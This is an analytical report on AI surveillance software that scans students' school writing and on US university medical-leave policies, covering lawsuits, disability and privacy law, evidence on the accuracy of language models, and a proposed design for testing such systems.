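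In a second case from Durham, a teacher promised a student confidentiality for an assignment related to mental health, according to Glenn Thompson, who was in the class. Gaggle then alerted school officials to something private the student had disclosed. Thompson said that nobody in the class, including the teacher, knew about the trial, so the teacher had apparently made the promise in good faith.

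Surveys showed most staff in Durham found Gaggle helpful. The board still voted to stop using it in 2023 because the district decided the benefits weren't worth the risk of outing students or damaging their relationships with adults.

### Police, psychiatric examination and arrest

Two of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined said their own staff could respond to a crisis, including by contacting the police at their discretion. Lightspeed says it contacted the police directly in 0.09% of cases, and only after repeatedly failing to reach the district. If the percentage refers to all 582,000 incidents, Lightspeed contacted the police about 520 times in seven months. That figure excludes calls that schools made to the police after receiving an alert, and there could be many more of those.

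The best figure on psychiatric examination comes from Polk County, where officers told the Board of Education that the alerts had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases. That is about one case for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others.

Some of those students may have been in immediate danger, and an examination may have kept them alive. The district hasn't said how many were found by doctors to be at risk, how long they stayed or how they were doing a month later, and it did not comment to Lurye. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told her that a very high proportion of children remember an involuntary examination as "a really traumatic and damaging experience". This is an advocate's summary, not a measured rate, but if Boyd is broadly right, a school should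 want much stronger evidence for an involuntary examination than for a conversation with a counsellor.

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan in a chat tied to her school email account and called her "Mexican", which she wasn't. When one asked what she was planning for Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. Her school's Gaggle software flagged the joke, and she was arrested before the morning was over.

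According to a lawsuit her parents filed against the school system, she was interrogated and strip-searched, and they couldn't talk to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation. Her mother called the joke "wrong" and "stupid" but said the context showed that it wasn't a threat.

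The girl's mother blamed the software for reading a joke literally, but people at the school and in the police could have read the rest of the chat. Tennessee had just passed a zero-tolerance law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A rule like that leaves little room for human review. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

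A general-purpose model might have recognised the joke from the teasing that came before it. It might still have flagged the joke, particularly if it had been instructed to flag any mention of killing, and the same law would then have applied.

Deleting a message doesn't always prevent an alert. A student at a Florida arts school learned that two others had typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed's software had already registered the text, and "they were taken away like five minutes later," she told Lurye. This matters for personal writing because many people write a furious sentence to vent their anger, then delete it.

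### The schools' case for monitoring

Schools can find monitoring worthwhile even when many of the alerts are false. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has alerted them to dozens of cases in which suicide or violence seemed imminent. Anne Costello, a school board member, said people sometimes have to consider "the trade for the greater good". O'Daffer and colleagues cite research in which most parents, teachers and administrators supported monitoring to detect students at risk of harming themselves or others, while students had mixed opinions.

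Lightspeed quotes several school employees who credit its product with saving students. One school police officer said that in two years it had helped him identify and get help for three students who were considering suicide. Another official described alerts that stopped "several suicide incidents", including one involving a student with three previous attempts. Vendors choose their testimonials, but there is no reason to think these people are making it up. Thousands of districts scan what millions of students write, so it would be surprising if the software never found anyone in danger.

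Some students use the software to ask for help. Susan Enfield, a former superintendent near Seattle, described a middle school student, possibly a victim of trafficking, who wrote messages knowing that a staff member would read them through Gaggle.

Lightspeed also objects to the way critics count false alarms. If a student jokes about self-harm or quotes a song lyric, it argues, an alert is still a "system doing its job", because someone should look into it. This argument has some merit. A counsellor in Vancouver said that alerts helped her meet and build relationships with students she didn't know. But the argument holds only when the response stops at looking into the alert, and in the case of the girl in Tennessee it went further. A vendor that doesn't count jokes as false positives can also report a low false-positive rate however many students it flags for joking.

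Knowing whether monitoring saves lives requires estimating what would have happened without it. A flagged student might have told a friend anyway, or never acted on the thought. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) notes that monitoring companies base their claims of saving thousands of lives on internal data about their alerts.

Bryan and Lurye reported in March 2025 that no independent research had shown that monitoring measurably reduced student suicide or violence. They also cite a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The lack of evidence partly reflects how hard the question is to answer, and it doesn't prove that monitoring fails.

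The Vancouver district, for example, has roughly 22,000 students. Spittal and colleagues give a general-population rate of about 0.01% a year, which would mean about two deaths a year in a group that size, though the rate among schoolchildren may be lower. Even if monitoring halved the number of deaths, nobody could distinguish the change from chance in one district over a few years. A convincing study would need to compare hundreds of districts that adopted the software at different times, and check that they didn't hire more counsellors in the same year.

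Counsellors may matter more than the software. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that if a school doesn't have enough of them, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention". Vancouver's latest three-year contract cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counsellor. One person couldn't read everything that 22,000 students write, but students could talk to that person, and somebody has to respond to the alerts anyway.

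Owasso's experience shows how little an alert can accomplish alone. The district received 168 harassment alerts in the 2023–24 school year, when a nonbinary student died by suicide after relentless bullying. A federal investigation later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. One death can't show that monitoring doesn't work. But these families had reported the harassment themselves, so the problem was the district's response rather than a failure to detect the harassment.

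### Whether students write less openly

Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop when she found out about Gaggle. She avoided even questions about her period because she didn't want the office to call her in. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. The district had refused her father's request that she use her own computer.

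The Vancouver counsellor said that students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". They might use a private phone or a code word, or say nothing. A participant in the study by Quan and colleagues had begun to soften her wording because a support program exaggerated her feelings. Students who expect a call to their parents have a stronger reason to soften theirs.

These individual accounts can't show how common the reaction is. Some students may not know about the monitoring, and others may not care. Lightspeed quotes an official who says students are "well aware" of its software and know that the school is there to support them. The student near Seattle wrote more because an adult was reading.

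A school would struggle to detect this harm from its own records. If students stop writing about their problems on school accounts, the number of alerts falls, just as it would if their mental health improved. The students who keep triggering alerts may be those who don't know about the software or have no other device. O'Daffer and colleagues conclude that students with only school-provided devices face heavier surveillance, so a student whose family can't afford a laptop has fewer places to keep a private diary.

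Monitoring may also interfere with requests for help. The students suing the Lawrence district allege that Gaggle often intercepted students' messages about mental health before they reached teachers, counsellors or parents, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. The court hasn't tested this allegation. If it is true, a student who wrote to a counsellor for help could get no answer and then hear from an administrator they don't know.

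Patterson answers such concerns by arguing that school computers are the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, because the school may be liable if a student makes a threat. Students could reasonably accept that rule if they knew about it. But the rule is harder to reconcile with assignments that ask students to write honestly about themselves on their school accounts.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

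Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. Several had worked on student newspapers, and they had already objected to Gaggle for more than a year. According to The Budget (2025), the Lawrence High School paper, a lawyer for the students demanded in May 2024 that the district stop. The district refused in June, and the school board renewed the contract in July.

The students' case rests partly on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. They say the software let school leaders see student journalists' work before publication and removed files without warning. They also say it flagged and took art and photography that broke no rule. The district agreed in April 2024 to exempt student journalists from monitoring, but the students allege that it never did.

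The other part rests on the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. The complaint objects that the district searches every student's files all day without reason to suspect the student of anything, and calls this "drag-net searches and seizures".

The district and the students disagree about how far the monitoring reaches. Kautsch (2025), in *In loco parentis, or just plain loco*, notes that the district's website said Gaggle "cannot and does not monitor personal devices". The students say it flagged emails sent from personal phones through school accounts. Both statements could be true, because software that scans an account doesn't need to be installed on the phone. Students may not realize that their school accounts are still monitored when they use their own phones.

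In October 2025, the district asked the court to dismiss the claims, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. It did not tell the court that it had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods. The new contract cost $14,700 for the school year, below the $20,000 that would have required a board vote. The superintendent said the district had switched to save money.

The district also argues that it needs such software to keep students safe and comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act. Sources disagree about how much monitoring the Act requires. Lightspeed says it requires schools to monitor students' online activity. O'Daffer and colleagues say it requires web filtering, which blocks certain content, and they treat scanning students' own messages and documents as distinct and more invasive.

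The Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* reports that Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled on the early motions in April 2026. She removed the school board and two administrators from the case, and dismissed graduates' requests for an order against future monitoring because the district no longer monitors them. But she let the First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue, and rejected the argument that dropping Gaggle had ended the dispute. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* quotes her finding that, apart from the change of vendor, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior".

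The students' clearest victory so far concerns public records. Student journalists had asked for documents about the switch to ManagedMethods and waited months for a proper answer. Vratil found in April that the district had violated the Kansas Open Records Act, and in June that it had not acted in good faith. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026) quotes her calling the district's response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing". *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district must pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. These rulings do not decide whether the monitoring itself was lawful.

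Kautsch, a media lawyer, expects the constitutional question to depend largely on whether the monitoring was closely enough related to student safety to justify the intrusion. If so, the district could point to the dozens of threats that officials say Gaggle detected, and the students could point to the hundreds of alerts that those officials judged to be non-issues. Vratil had not ruled on the constitutional question by the end of September 2026, when a jury trial was still scheduled for January 2027.

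## Consequences for enrolment and academic standing

A university that believes an adult student is in danger can call a parent, as a school can for a child, but it can also end the student's term, take away their room and decide when they may return. CS-Guide's strongest responses are referrals and reminders about dropping courses, but a referral brings a student to the attention of people who can take stronger action.

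In the university cases described here, people made the decisions. Neither the settlements nor the published accounts of the lawsuits mention software that read students' writing. The cases still show what a misreading could lead to, because a university that believed a model's label would probably follow the same procedures.

### Who decides, and what it costs

Most students who take leave for health reasons do so voluntarily. Brown University counted about 90 medical leaves a year from 2018 to 2021, including leaves for injuries and physical illness, and The Dartmouth (2023) reports about 75 a year at Dartmouth College. Forced leaves for health reasons are harder to count. Harvard approved 242 requests for leave in 2014–15 and placed 54 students on involuntary leave, according to The Harvard Crimson (2018), but the figures don't show how many of the 54 had mental health problems.

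The table summarises the rules at Yale and Stanford. Yale's come from Yale College's *Time Away and Return*. Stanford's come from a policy the university still uses, which is attached to Disability Rights Advocates' *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019).

| Step | Who decides | Evidence | What the student may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a course | The student, often on an adviser's advice | None needed | Credits, and sometimes a scholarship or visa status |
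| Voluntary medical leave (Yale) | A college committee, at the student's request and with a university clinician's support | A meeting with the clinician, and any letter from the student's own | The term's courses, their room, and usually at least one more term |
| Forced medical leave (both) | The dean of students | An assessment of the risk and of ways to reduce it | The same, and at Stanford also access to campus and campus jobs |
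| Emergency ban (Stanford) | The dean of students | The dean's judgment that a threat is imminent or ongoing | Access to campus during the review |
| Suspension (Yale) | Usually a disciplinary committee | A finding that the student broke a rule | Access to campus, email and the library |

Suppose a Yale student goes on medical leave in mid-October. Yale ordinarily withdraws them from their courses, though they may pass a course if they have already done most of the work. Students typically stay away for at least one full term after the term in which they leave, and can return only at the start of a term. This student would miss the spring, apply by June 1 and return in the fall, a year behind.

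Refunds depend on the date of the leave and on whether the student bought tuition insurance. If a student with federal aid withdraws before 60% of the term is over, part of the aid normally goes back to the government, and the student may owe the college the difference. Repayment of long-term loans usually starts six months after enrolment ends, so in this example it begins in April, while the student is still away. Courses at another college don't always make up the lost time. *Students grapple with bureaucracy, lack of clarity after returning from medical leave* (The Daily Northwestern, 2019) reports that Northwestern gave no credit at the time for courses taken during a medical leave.

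International students in the United States can also lose the right to stay there. A student on an F-1 visa normally has to study full time, so dropping one course can endanger their status unless the university's international office approves it first. The office can authorise a lighter load for medical reasons, but only with a letter from a doctor or psychologist. A student who withdraws with approval has generally had 15 days to leave the country. Automated advice to drop a course could therefore do much more harm to an international student than to a US classmate.

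Staff who fear that a student may hurt other people often involve a threat assessment team. These teams usually include people from student affairs, campus police and counselling, who gather information about the student and recommend a response. Virginia has required them at public universities since 2008, the year after the Virginia Tech shooting. At Stanford, the team must include a mental health care expert, and its members can refer a student to the dean, who decides about leave. If a model wrongly labelled an angry joke as a threat, that could also start this process.

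### Stanford and the choice to leave

In May 2018, a coalition of student groups and several students sued Stanford for discriminating against students with mental health disabilities. They said the university coerced students into taking leave instead of trying to meet their needs on campus, and that students on leave were "effectively banished", according to The Daily Beast's *Lawsuit*. The allegations covered Stanford's treatment of students who had been in hospital after suicide attempts (Mountain View Voice, 2019).

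Stanford settled in 2019 without admitting liability and paid $495,000 towards the students' legal costs. Under the new policy, the dean must tell a student in writing why a forced leave is being considered, and must look for accommodations that would let them stay, such as fewer courses or a different room. The dean must also give significant weight to the opinion of the student's own clinician. A staff member not involved in the decision answers the student's questions, and the student has a week to appeal. The Stanford Daily reported that students returning from leave no longer have to write a statement justifying their readiness, a requirement that some plaintiffs felt had made them take the blame for being ill.

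The court could enforce the agreement for two years. That period is over, but the policy, which took effect in January 2020, was still on Stanford's website in 2026. It still lets the dean force a student to leave because of a risk to their own safety. The student's transcript then reads "Leave of Absence", and they generally have to stay away for at least one full quarter.

Before placing a student on involuntary leave, Stanford offers a voluntary one. Accepting spares the student a formal finding, but someone who expects to lose may accept without challenging the evidence. Students who accept have two business days to change their mind, although the leave stays in effect for up to a week after that. At Brown, an associate dean said in 2015 that all leaves were voluntary, but many students told The Brown Daily Herald (2015) that they had felt forced, including one who had only the rest of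 the night to pack after signing the paperwork.

### Yale's old and new rules

Two students and Elis for Rachael, a group of Yale alumni, students and families, sued Yale in November 2022. The group formed after a first-year student, Rachael Shaw-Rosenbaum, died by suicide in 2021. Current and former students said Yale had threatened to force them out if they didn't leave voluntarily, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale's mental health policy reform* (2024).

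Lucy Kim, who had a rare sleep disorder, took a medical withdrawal in December 2021. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Lawsuit over mental health policies is settled* reports that she had 72 hours to leave her dormitory, lost her Yale health insurance and had no guarantee that she could come back. She rented an apartment in New Haven and worked as a tutor until Yale reinstated her the following fall.

Yale changed some rules in January 2023 and agreed to more changes in a settlement that August. The table compares the old rules for students who left after the fifteenth day of a term with the rules for medical leave in 2026.

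| | Before 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the dormitory | Within 72 hours | Usually within 72 hours |
| Visiting campus | Only with a dean's permission | Allowed as a guest |
| Yale health insurance | Lost | Available for a year, at the student's expense unless aid helps |
| Time away | At least one full term after the one they left | Set individually, but typically still at least one full term |
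| Courses elsewhere before return | Two, with at least a B | Only after more than four terms away |

Yale also began offering part-time study to some students with urgent medical needs. ABA Journal's *Yale and student group settle dispute over mental health needs* reports that students granted this at the start of a term pay half the tuition. The January rules still expected students on leave to be "constructively occupied". The August settlement removed that requirement, according to the Bazelon Center's *Elis for Rachael v. Yale University Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet* (2023).

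A judge approved the settlement in *Elis for Rachael, Inc. v. Yale University* on August 28, 2023 (Vladeck, Raskin & Clark, 2023). The parties had asked for three years of court oversight, which would have ended in August 2026. Yale has kept the main changes, but its dean of students can still force a student to take leave, a power that Yale Daily News (2023) described as a primary concern of the lawsuit. A student who refuses to cooperate with the university's assessment can also be forced to take leave.

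### Recovering from an illness the student never had

Returning from a leave can be harder than taking one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement Under the Americans with Disabilities Act* sets out the government's claim that Brown refused to readmit students from leaves between 2012 and 2017, even though they had met all its requirements and their own clinicians supported their return. Brown denied breaking the law, but agreed in 2021 to pay up to $684,000 to compensate students. It also agreed to base decisions on "the best available objective medical evidence" and to explain every refusal in detail.

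A student who went on leave because of a misreading would also have no recovery to document if they were never ill. To return to Yale from medical leave, students describe what led to the leave and what treatment they received, and a clinician's letter ordinarily covers their progress in recovering. A clinician could truthfully write that they had found no disorder, but the university might take this as a sign that the student had hidden one.

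Yale says it clears the vast majority of students to return on their first request, so most would probably come back, but they would still have lost the time they spent away.

### Danger to oneself under disability law

Title II of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers public colleges, Title III covers private ones, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers both (Holland & Knight, *Threat Assessments on Campus*, 2014). Section 504 applies only to colleges that take federal money, but nearly all do. Depression and anxiety can be disabilities under these laws. The ADA also protects people whom an institution wrongly regards as disabled, unless the supposed condition is minor and short-lived, so a healthy student excluded after a misreading might have a claim.

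A public college may exclude someone who poses a "direct threat" to the health or safety of others. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Direct threat* (2010), requires an individual assessment based on current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence. The college must consider how serious the risk is, how long it will last, how likely the harm is and whether changing its own practices would reduce the danger. Both this regulation and the rule for private colleges refer only to danger to others.

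Until that regulation took effect in 2011, many universities relied on an Education Department interpretation under which a direct threat included danger to oneself. They were then unsure whether they could still send a suicidal student home. According to an article from NASPA, an association of student affairs staff, forced leave for self-harm became inherently discriminatory unless the behaviour also warranted discipline. The department's Office for Civil Rights seemed to agree. Inside Higher Ed reported that the office got Western Michigan University to limit its rules to threats to others.

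The office later described a more permissive position. *Helping Students at Risk of Self-Harm* (McDonough, 2019) summarises principles that a department official gave university lawyers in January 2018. As a last resort, colleges may force a student at risk of self-harm to leave, if they have assessed the student individually, considered accommodations and given the student a fair chance to object. Rules that single out particular diagnoses or treat mental illness differently from other illnesses would be problematic, as would sending every case of self-harm to the disciplinary system with no alternative.

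This is informal guidance, and McDonough was a lawyer for an association of universities. But the policies at Stanford and Yale, which came out of settlements with disability lawyers, also allow forced leave for students who are a danger to themselves. In practice, a university can probably force such leave if it follows these steps, though no regulation expressly says so. Students continue to challenge how universities use their powers. *Dismissed WVU med student alleges disability discrimination* (Dickerson, 2026) reports a federal lawsuit by a former medical student at West Virginia University. No court has yet tested the allegations.

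### Whether a model's label would be enough

A label such as "severe depression" or "mental health: true" could not meet these standards on its own. It gives no information about how long a risk will last, how likely harm is or whether a lighter course load would help. Stanford's policy also prohibits basing decisions about a student's own safety on "mere speculation, stereotypes, or generalizations", and a label inferred from how other people write is close to a generalization.

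In the earlier example of a tool that flags about 500 students in 10,000 for suicide risk, each flagged student would have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying by suicide that year. That is ten times the average, but it is very weak evidence that a particular student should leave.

The regulation calls for the best available evidence. A university that has a model's label also has the journal, the student and usually a clinician who could talk to the student, so it should use the label to direct someone to that evidence. A university could object that deans' impressions are unreliable too, that nobody has measured their error rate, and that a label might be more objective than a dean's hunch if the model had known precision among similar students. That is a fair criticism of hunches, but the journal, the student and the clinician would still be better evidence than either.

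The greater danger is at the start of the process, where no standard of evidence applies. Stanford's dean can open a review after hearing about a student from an adviser, a department or almost anyone else. The dean may ask for the student's medical information and, if the student refuses, may proceed with whatever is already available. At Yale, refusing to cooperate can itself lead to forced leave. A false label that would never justify forced leave could therefore still lead to a review, and a frightened student might agree to take leave to end it.

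The student with the statistics exam could be in this position. If an official read only "possible suicide risk", the student would have to persuade the official that "will kill me" was a joke. Reading the entry and asking the student about it over coffee might settle the matter in ten minutes.

### Seeing and correcting the record

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives college students the right to see their education records, meaning records that directly relate to them and are kept by the college or someone acting for it. A stored journal and a model's label would normally qualify. The definition excludes clinicians' treatment records, as long as only people providing treatment see them, and private notes that a staff member keeps as a memory aid.

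A college has up to 45 days to show a student the record, but students at Stanford and Yale have only a week to appeal a forced leave, so the deadline could pass before they see the label. Stanford's written notice must include the reasons for considering leave, but the policy doesn't specifically require the dean to mention that a program's output prompted the review. If the software didn't store the label, the college may have no record of it to show.

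A student can ask the college to amend an inaccurate or misleading record, and can have a hearing if the college refuses. If they lose, they can add a statement that stays with the record. This procedure works well for a wrong date but less well for a judgment, because the Education Department has long held that students can't use it to overturn opinions or substantive decisions. A college could argue that the label "moderately depressed" is an opinion. The student could still add a statement that the sentence about the exam was a joke, but staff who had already seen the label might never read it.

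FERPA usually requires a student's consent before a college shares their records with outsiders, but in a health or safety emergency the college can share them with parents, police or others who need the information to protect someone. The college must be able to explain the "articulable and significant threat", and must record it along with whom it told. An official who knew only that a program had flagged a student's writing would struggle to explain the threat, while one who had read a line such as "will kill me" could point to it, even if they had misunderstood it.

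The Education Department won't override a college's decision to disclose under FERPA's emergency exception if the college had a rational basis for it at the time. This protects officials who make an honest mistake in a hurry, but gives little help to a student whose parents have already heard that their child is suicidal. Students also can't sue a college for violating FERPA. Staff don't need the emergency exception to share a label with colleagues who have a legitimate educational reason to see it, or with parents who claim the student as a dependant for tax purposes.

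### Why universities act early

Universities have good reasons to act quickly. Some students need more care than a campus clinic can provide, and a student in a crisis may not recognise how ill they are. Brown says that students who return too soon sometimes continue to struggle. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *What if Yale finds out?* (2023) quotes a reply in which Yale objected to the "damaging narrative" that staying in college matters more than taking time off.

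Colleges also fear lawsuits. In 2018, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in favour of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and its staff in a case over a student's suicide, but said that colleges can have a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent one. The duty applies when a college actually knows that a student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before, or has stated plans or intentions to do so, but not when it knows only that the student has suicidal thoughts.

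The ruling gives universities a reason to respond to clear warnings, but not to send every unhappy student home. McDonough's examples of reasonable measures are starting a prevention protocol, telling an emergency contact and calling emergency services, and they don't include forced leave. The court also said that colleges should not monitor every aspect of students' lives.

If only a model has read a student's journal, it is unclear whether the university "actually knows" about a plan the student wrote there. A cautious lawyer might advise the university to act on every flag in case a court decides that it did know. Alicia Floyd, a co-founder of Elis for Rachael, already thinks that Yale's habit of "weighing out the liability" can overshadow what is best for the student.

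### Does leave help, and does fear of it keep students silent?

No study seems to have compared students whom universities forced to leave with similar students who stayed. Such a study would be difficult because those forced to leave were probably more ill to begin with. A leave of absence can remove the pressure of exams and make room for intensive treatment, but it can also take away friends, housing and a therapist in the same month.

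Brown says that the great majority of students who go on leave and achieve "sustained stability" return and finish their degrees. This claim covers voluntary leaves and excludes students who don't recover. In a 2018 study, Dr Heyman, identified as the author in Times Higher Education's *Yale lawsuit signals US struggles on mental health exclusions*, gave failing grades to the leave policies of all eight Ivy League universities. The grades rate the policies and don't measure how the students fared.

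The evidence that fear keeps students from seeking help is also thin. According to Good Morning America, the Yale lawsuit claimed that some students might never seek help because they feared the withdrawal policies. Griffin Wilson, a Yale student, said he was severely depressed but stayed enrolled because the rules for returning put his place at risk. "I felt like I had to choose between my Yale education and my safety," he told the student paper. His account shows that fear of the rules kept at least one ill student from taking leave, but not how many students avoided counselling.

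If Yale's old rules had frightened students away from seeking help, more should have sought it after the 2023 reforms. But Yale also expanded its counselling service and shortened the waits over the same period, so either change could explain a rise in visits.

To reassure students, Stanford explains that counselling is confidential and that the dean generally hears from a counsellor only with the student's written consent. A journal handed in to a scholarship office lacks that protection. A student who is afraid of being sent home would be safer telling a counsellor about their despair than writing about it for the people who run the scholarship. Students who understood this would be unlikely to mention despair in the weekly journal.

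## Safeguards between a reading and a decision

### Telling students who reads their journals

Some students will write less openly if their university tells them who will read their journals. The university should still tell them, because otherwise it collects private information they never meant to share with it, as happened with the confidential assignment in Durham.

A useful notice would tell students that a program reads every entry, which staff can see the entry and the program's output, how soon someone will look, and what staff might do in the most serious case. The notice can't make the model more accurate, but a student who knows about the program can add "joking" after a line about an exam, or take a family problem to a counsellor instead. Some people still write when they know they have a reader. Users of the Korean diary app knew that a clinician would reply, though that clinician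 was there to help them and couldn't end their enrolment.

Consent is harder to arrange than notice. If a scholarship depends on the journal, a student who would lose the money by refusing the program has little choice. Refusing should therefore carry no penalty. A staff member could read the journal instead, or the student could fill in a short weekly check-in. Students could also mark individual entries as off limits to the program.

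Some of the most distressed students will refuse, and the program will miss them. If a university treated refusal as a warning sign, nobody could safely refuse.

### What the model returns

In CS-Guide, "true" for mental health could mean a bereavement or low motivation. A graded label with quoted evidence would distinguish the two. For the hypothetical entry about the third all-nighter, the output might be "possible mild distress", with the quotation "Haven't really talked to anyone since Sunday" and a note that "will kill me" is probably a figure of speech. Staff could then see whether a rating depended on one charged phrase. Ordinary code can also check that the quoted words appear in the entry, which would have caught the quotations that ChatGPT made up and attributed to Thomas Insel's diary.

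Code can't check whether a genuine quotation supports the conclusion. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents and asked the models to predict the adolescents' answers to eight questionnaires. The models were better at predicting things that messages show fairly directly, such as bad experiences with peers, than at predicting whether the adolescents felt supported. They often took kind messages from friends as proof that an adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent had reported otherwise. A reviewer who saw only the kind messages might well have agreed with the model.

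Ding and colleagues also examined 204 of the models' written reasoning traces and found that the models did not reliably notice when the messages did not provide enough evidence. This is a problem for the next safeguard, letting the model answer "cannot tell".

That option should reduce errors from forced answers, and it does seem to help. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that adding an explicit option to abstain from a medical multiple-choice question made models abstain more safely, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. But models don't use the option nearly enough. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), even the better models chose "insufficient information" in fewer than 40% of the cases where the correct answer was unavailable. When *CLEAR* (2026) added "I don't know" to the possible answers, only 4 of 17 models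 shifted towards it as expected, and more complex models tended to use it least.

All three studies used medical questions, which a researcher can make unanswerable by removing the right answer. That is harder to do with a diary, and models might answer "cannot tell" more often about a joke than about a diagnosis. Until someone tests this, a university shouldn't assume that a model's confidence is justified when it never answers "cannot tell".

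Another possible safeguard is to run each entry through several models, or several wordings of the prompt, and treat disagreement as "cannot tell". Lin's interviews suggest this might work, since the set-ups split evenly over one participant. However, models can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The university then has to decide what happens to the entries the model marks "cannot tell". If nobody reads them, the answer has the same effect as "no". Reading them all adds to the reviewers' work, and a model that gave this answer for a fifth of entries would be of little use.

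Comparing an entry with the writer's earlier ones addresses different errors. It could show that a student calls every exam lethal, or that one who used to write about her flatmates every week has stopped. The evidence that such comparison helps models is weak so far. In trials by Hryhoryeva and colleagues, giving models a person's own history helped little more than giving them examples from strangers, and the models tested by Ringwald and colleagues tracked day-to-day changes poorly. The Instagram study used archives averaging about 30,000 messages per person, but the models still confused support that friends offered with support that the person felt.

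Comparing an entry with a student's earlier ones can also hide distress. If a student has been miserable since September, a miserable entry in November looks normal for them. The model should therefore report both how distressed the entry seems and how much it differs from the earlier ones.

### A test on ordinary weeks

A university can't tell from published scores whether any of this works on its own students' journals, so it needs its own test. The design below is one way to test a system that flags students whom somebody should contact soon.

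The test should use entries drawn at random from the whole year, including dull weeks and exam weeks, with one entry per student. Selecting entries by searching for emotional words would bring in too many of the kind that models over-read. None of the students should have contributed to writing the prompt. A clinician who doesn't know the model's answer should interview each student within a few days of the entry and decide whether they needed contact. That decision is the reference label. Staff who labelled the entries only by reading them could miss the same hints as the model.

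The number of students depends mainly on how precisely the university wants to know the sensitivity. For a margin of error *d* around an expected sensitivity *s*, with 95% confidence, the number of affected students it needs is:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

With an expected sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is about 62. Because the draw is random, the university has to include many unaffected students to find them:

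| Share of students who need contact | Students to draw |
|---|---|
| 20% | 310 |
| 5% | 1,240 |
| 2% | 3,100 |

Suppose that 5% of 1,240 students need contact, and that the system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It would correctly flag about 50 students and wrongly flag about 59. Its estimated precision would be 46%, and the true figure would probably lie between 37% and 55%. The main test of CS-Guide had many more entries but only nine students.

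Most universities could not interview 1,240 people, but they could give everyone a short questionnaire, then interview the 109 flagged students, everyone else with a high score (perhaps another 150) and a random 100 of the rest. This would measure the precision with far fewer interviews, but the number of distressed students missed would remain uncertain. Each of those 100 would represent about ten students, so finding one more distressed person among them would noticeably lower the estimated sensitivity.

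The report on the test should include at least these results:

- Sensitivity, specificity and precision for each category, such as mental health or bereavement, with no pooled score in their place.
- False flags and misses for each group of students, including those who write in a second language.
- How many students the system flags repeatedly over a semester.
- How often the model answered "cannot tell", and how those students turned out to be.
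- How well a single question, "Would you like someone to contact you?", does on the same students.

If the system gives scores, the test should also check whether it ranks students correctly. Ding and colleagues found that predictions could be close to people's real scores but still fail to identify who had the greater difficulties. If everyone in a class scores between 4 and 8, a program that answers 6 every time is never wrong by more than 2, but it can't distinguish one student from another.

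Results for small groups will be rough. A group that makes up a tenth of the 1,240 would include about 118 unaffected students, and if the system wrongly flagged 5% of them, the true rate of wrong flags could be from about 2% to 10%. The group would include only about six affected students, too few to estimate how often the system misses them. The university would have to recruit more students from that group or admit that it doesn't know how well the system works for them.

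Students who are doing badly may be the least likely to turn up for an interview, which would make the system look better than it is. The results apply only to the model and prompt the university tested, so someone has to run the test again if the supplier replaces the model.

### A person who reads the whole entry

Before anyone records a flag under a student's name, a trained person should read the whole entry and talk to the student. The conversation can correct errors that no amount of text would reveal, such as taking a joke between friends or a story written for class literally.

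The university should keep a count of flags and outcomes, without names, to learn how often its system is wrong. A label stored under a student's name is harder to remove, because under American records law the student may only be able to add a statement to it.

Reviewers can also go along with the program. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight invented summaries of calls to a crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

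Some participants got no advice. The rest saw a language model's output, either as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or as a flag, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". For half of these groups, the researchers had deliberately trained the model to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

Without advice, neither the clinicians nor the other participants showed a clear bias. When the biased model gave recommendations, the odds that a clinician would call the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary didn't mention. The gaps were similar or larger among the other participants. Neither group showed a clear bias when the same model gave flags instead of recommendations.

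The next table shows how strongly people followed the model's advice. Each figure is the odds of calling the police when the advice favoured doing so, divided by the odds when it didn't. A value of 1 means the advice made no difference.

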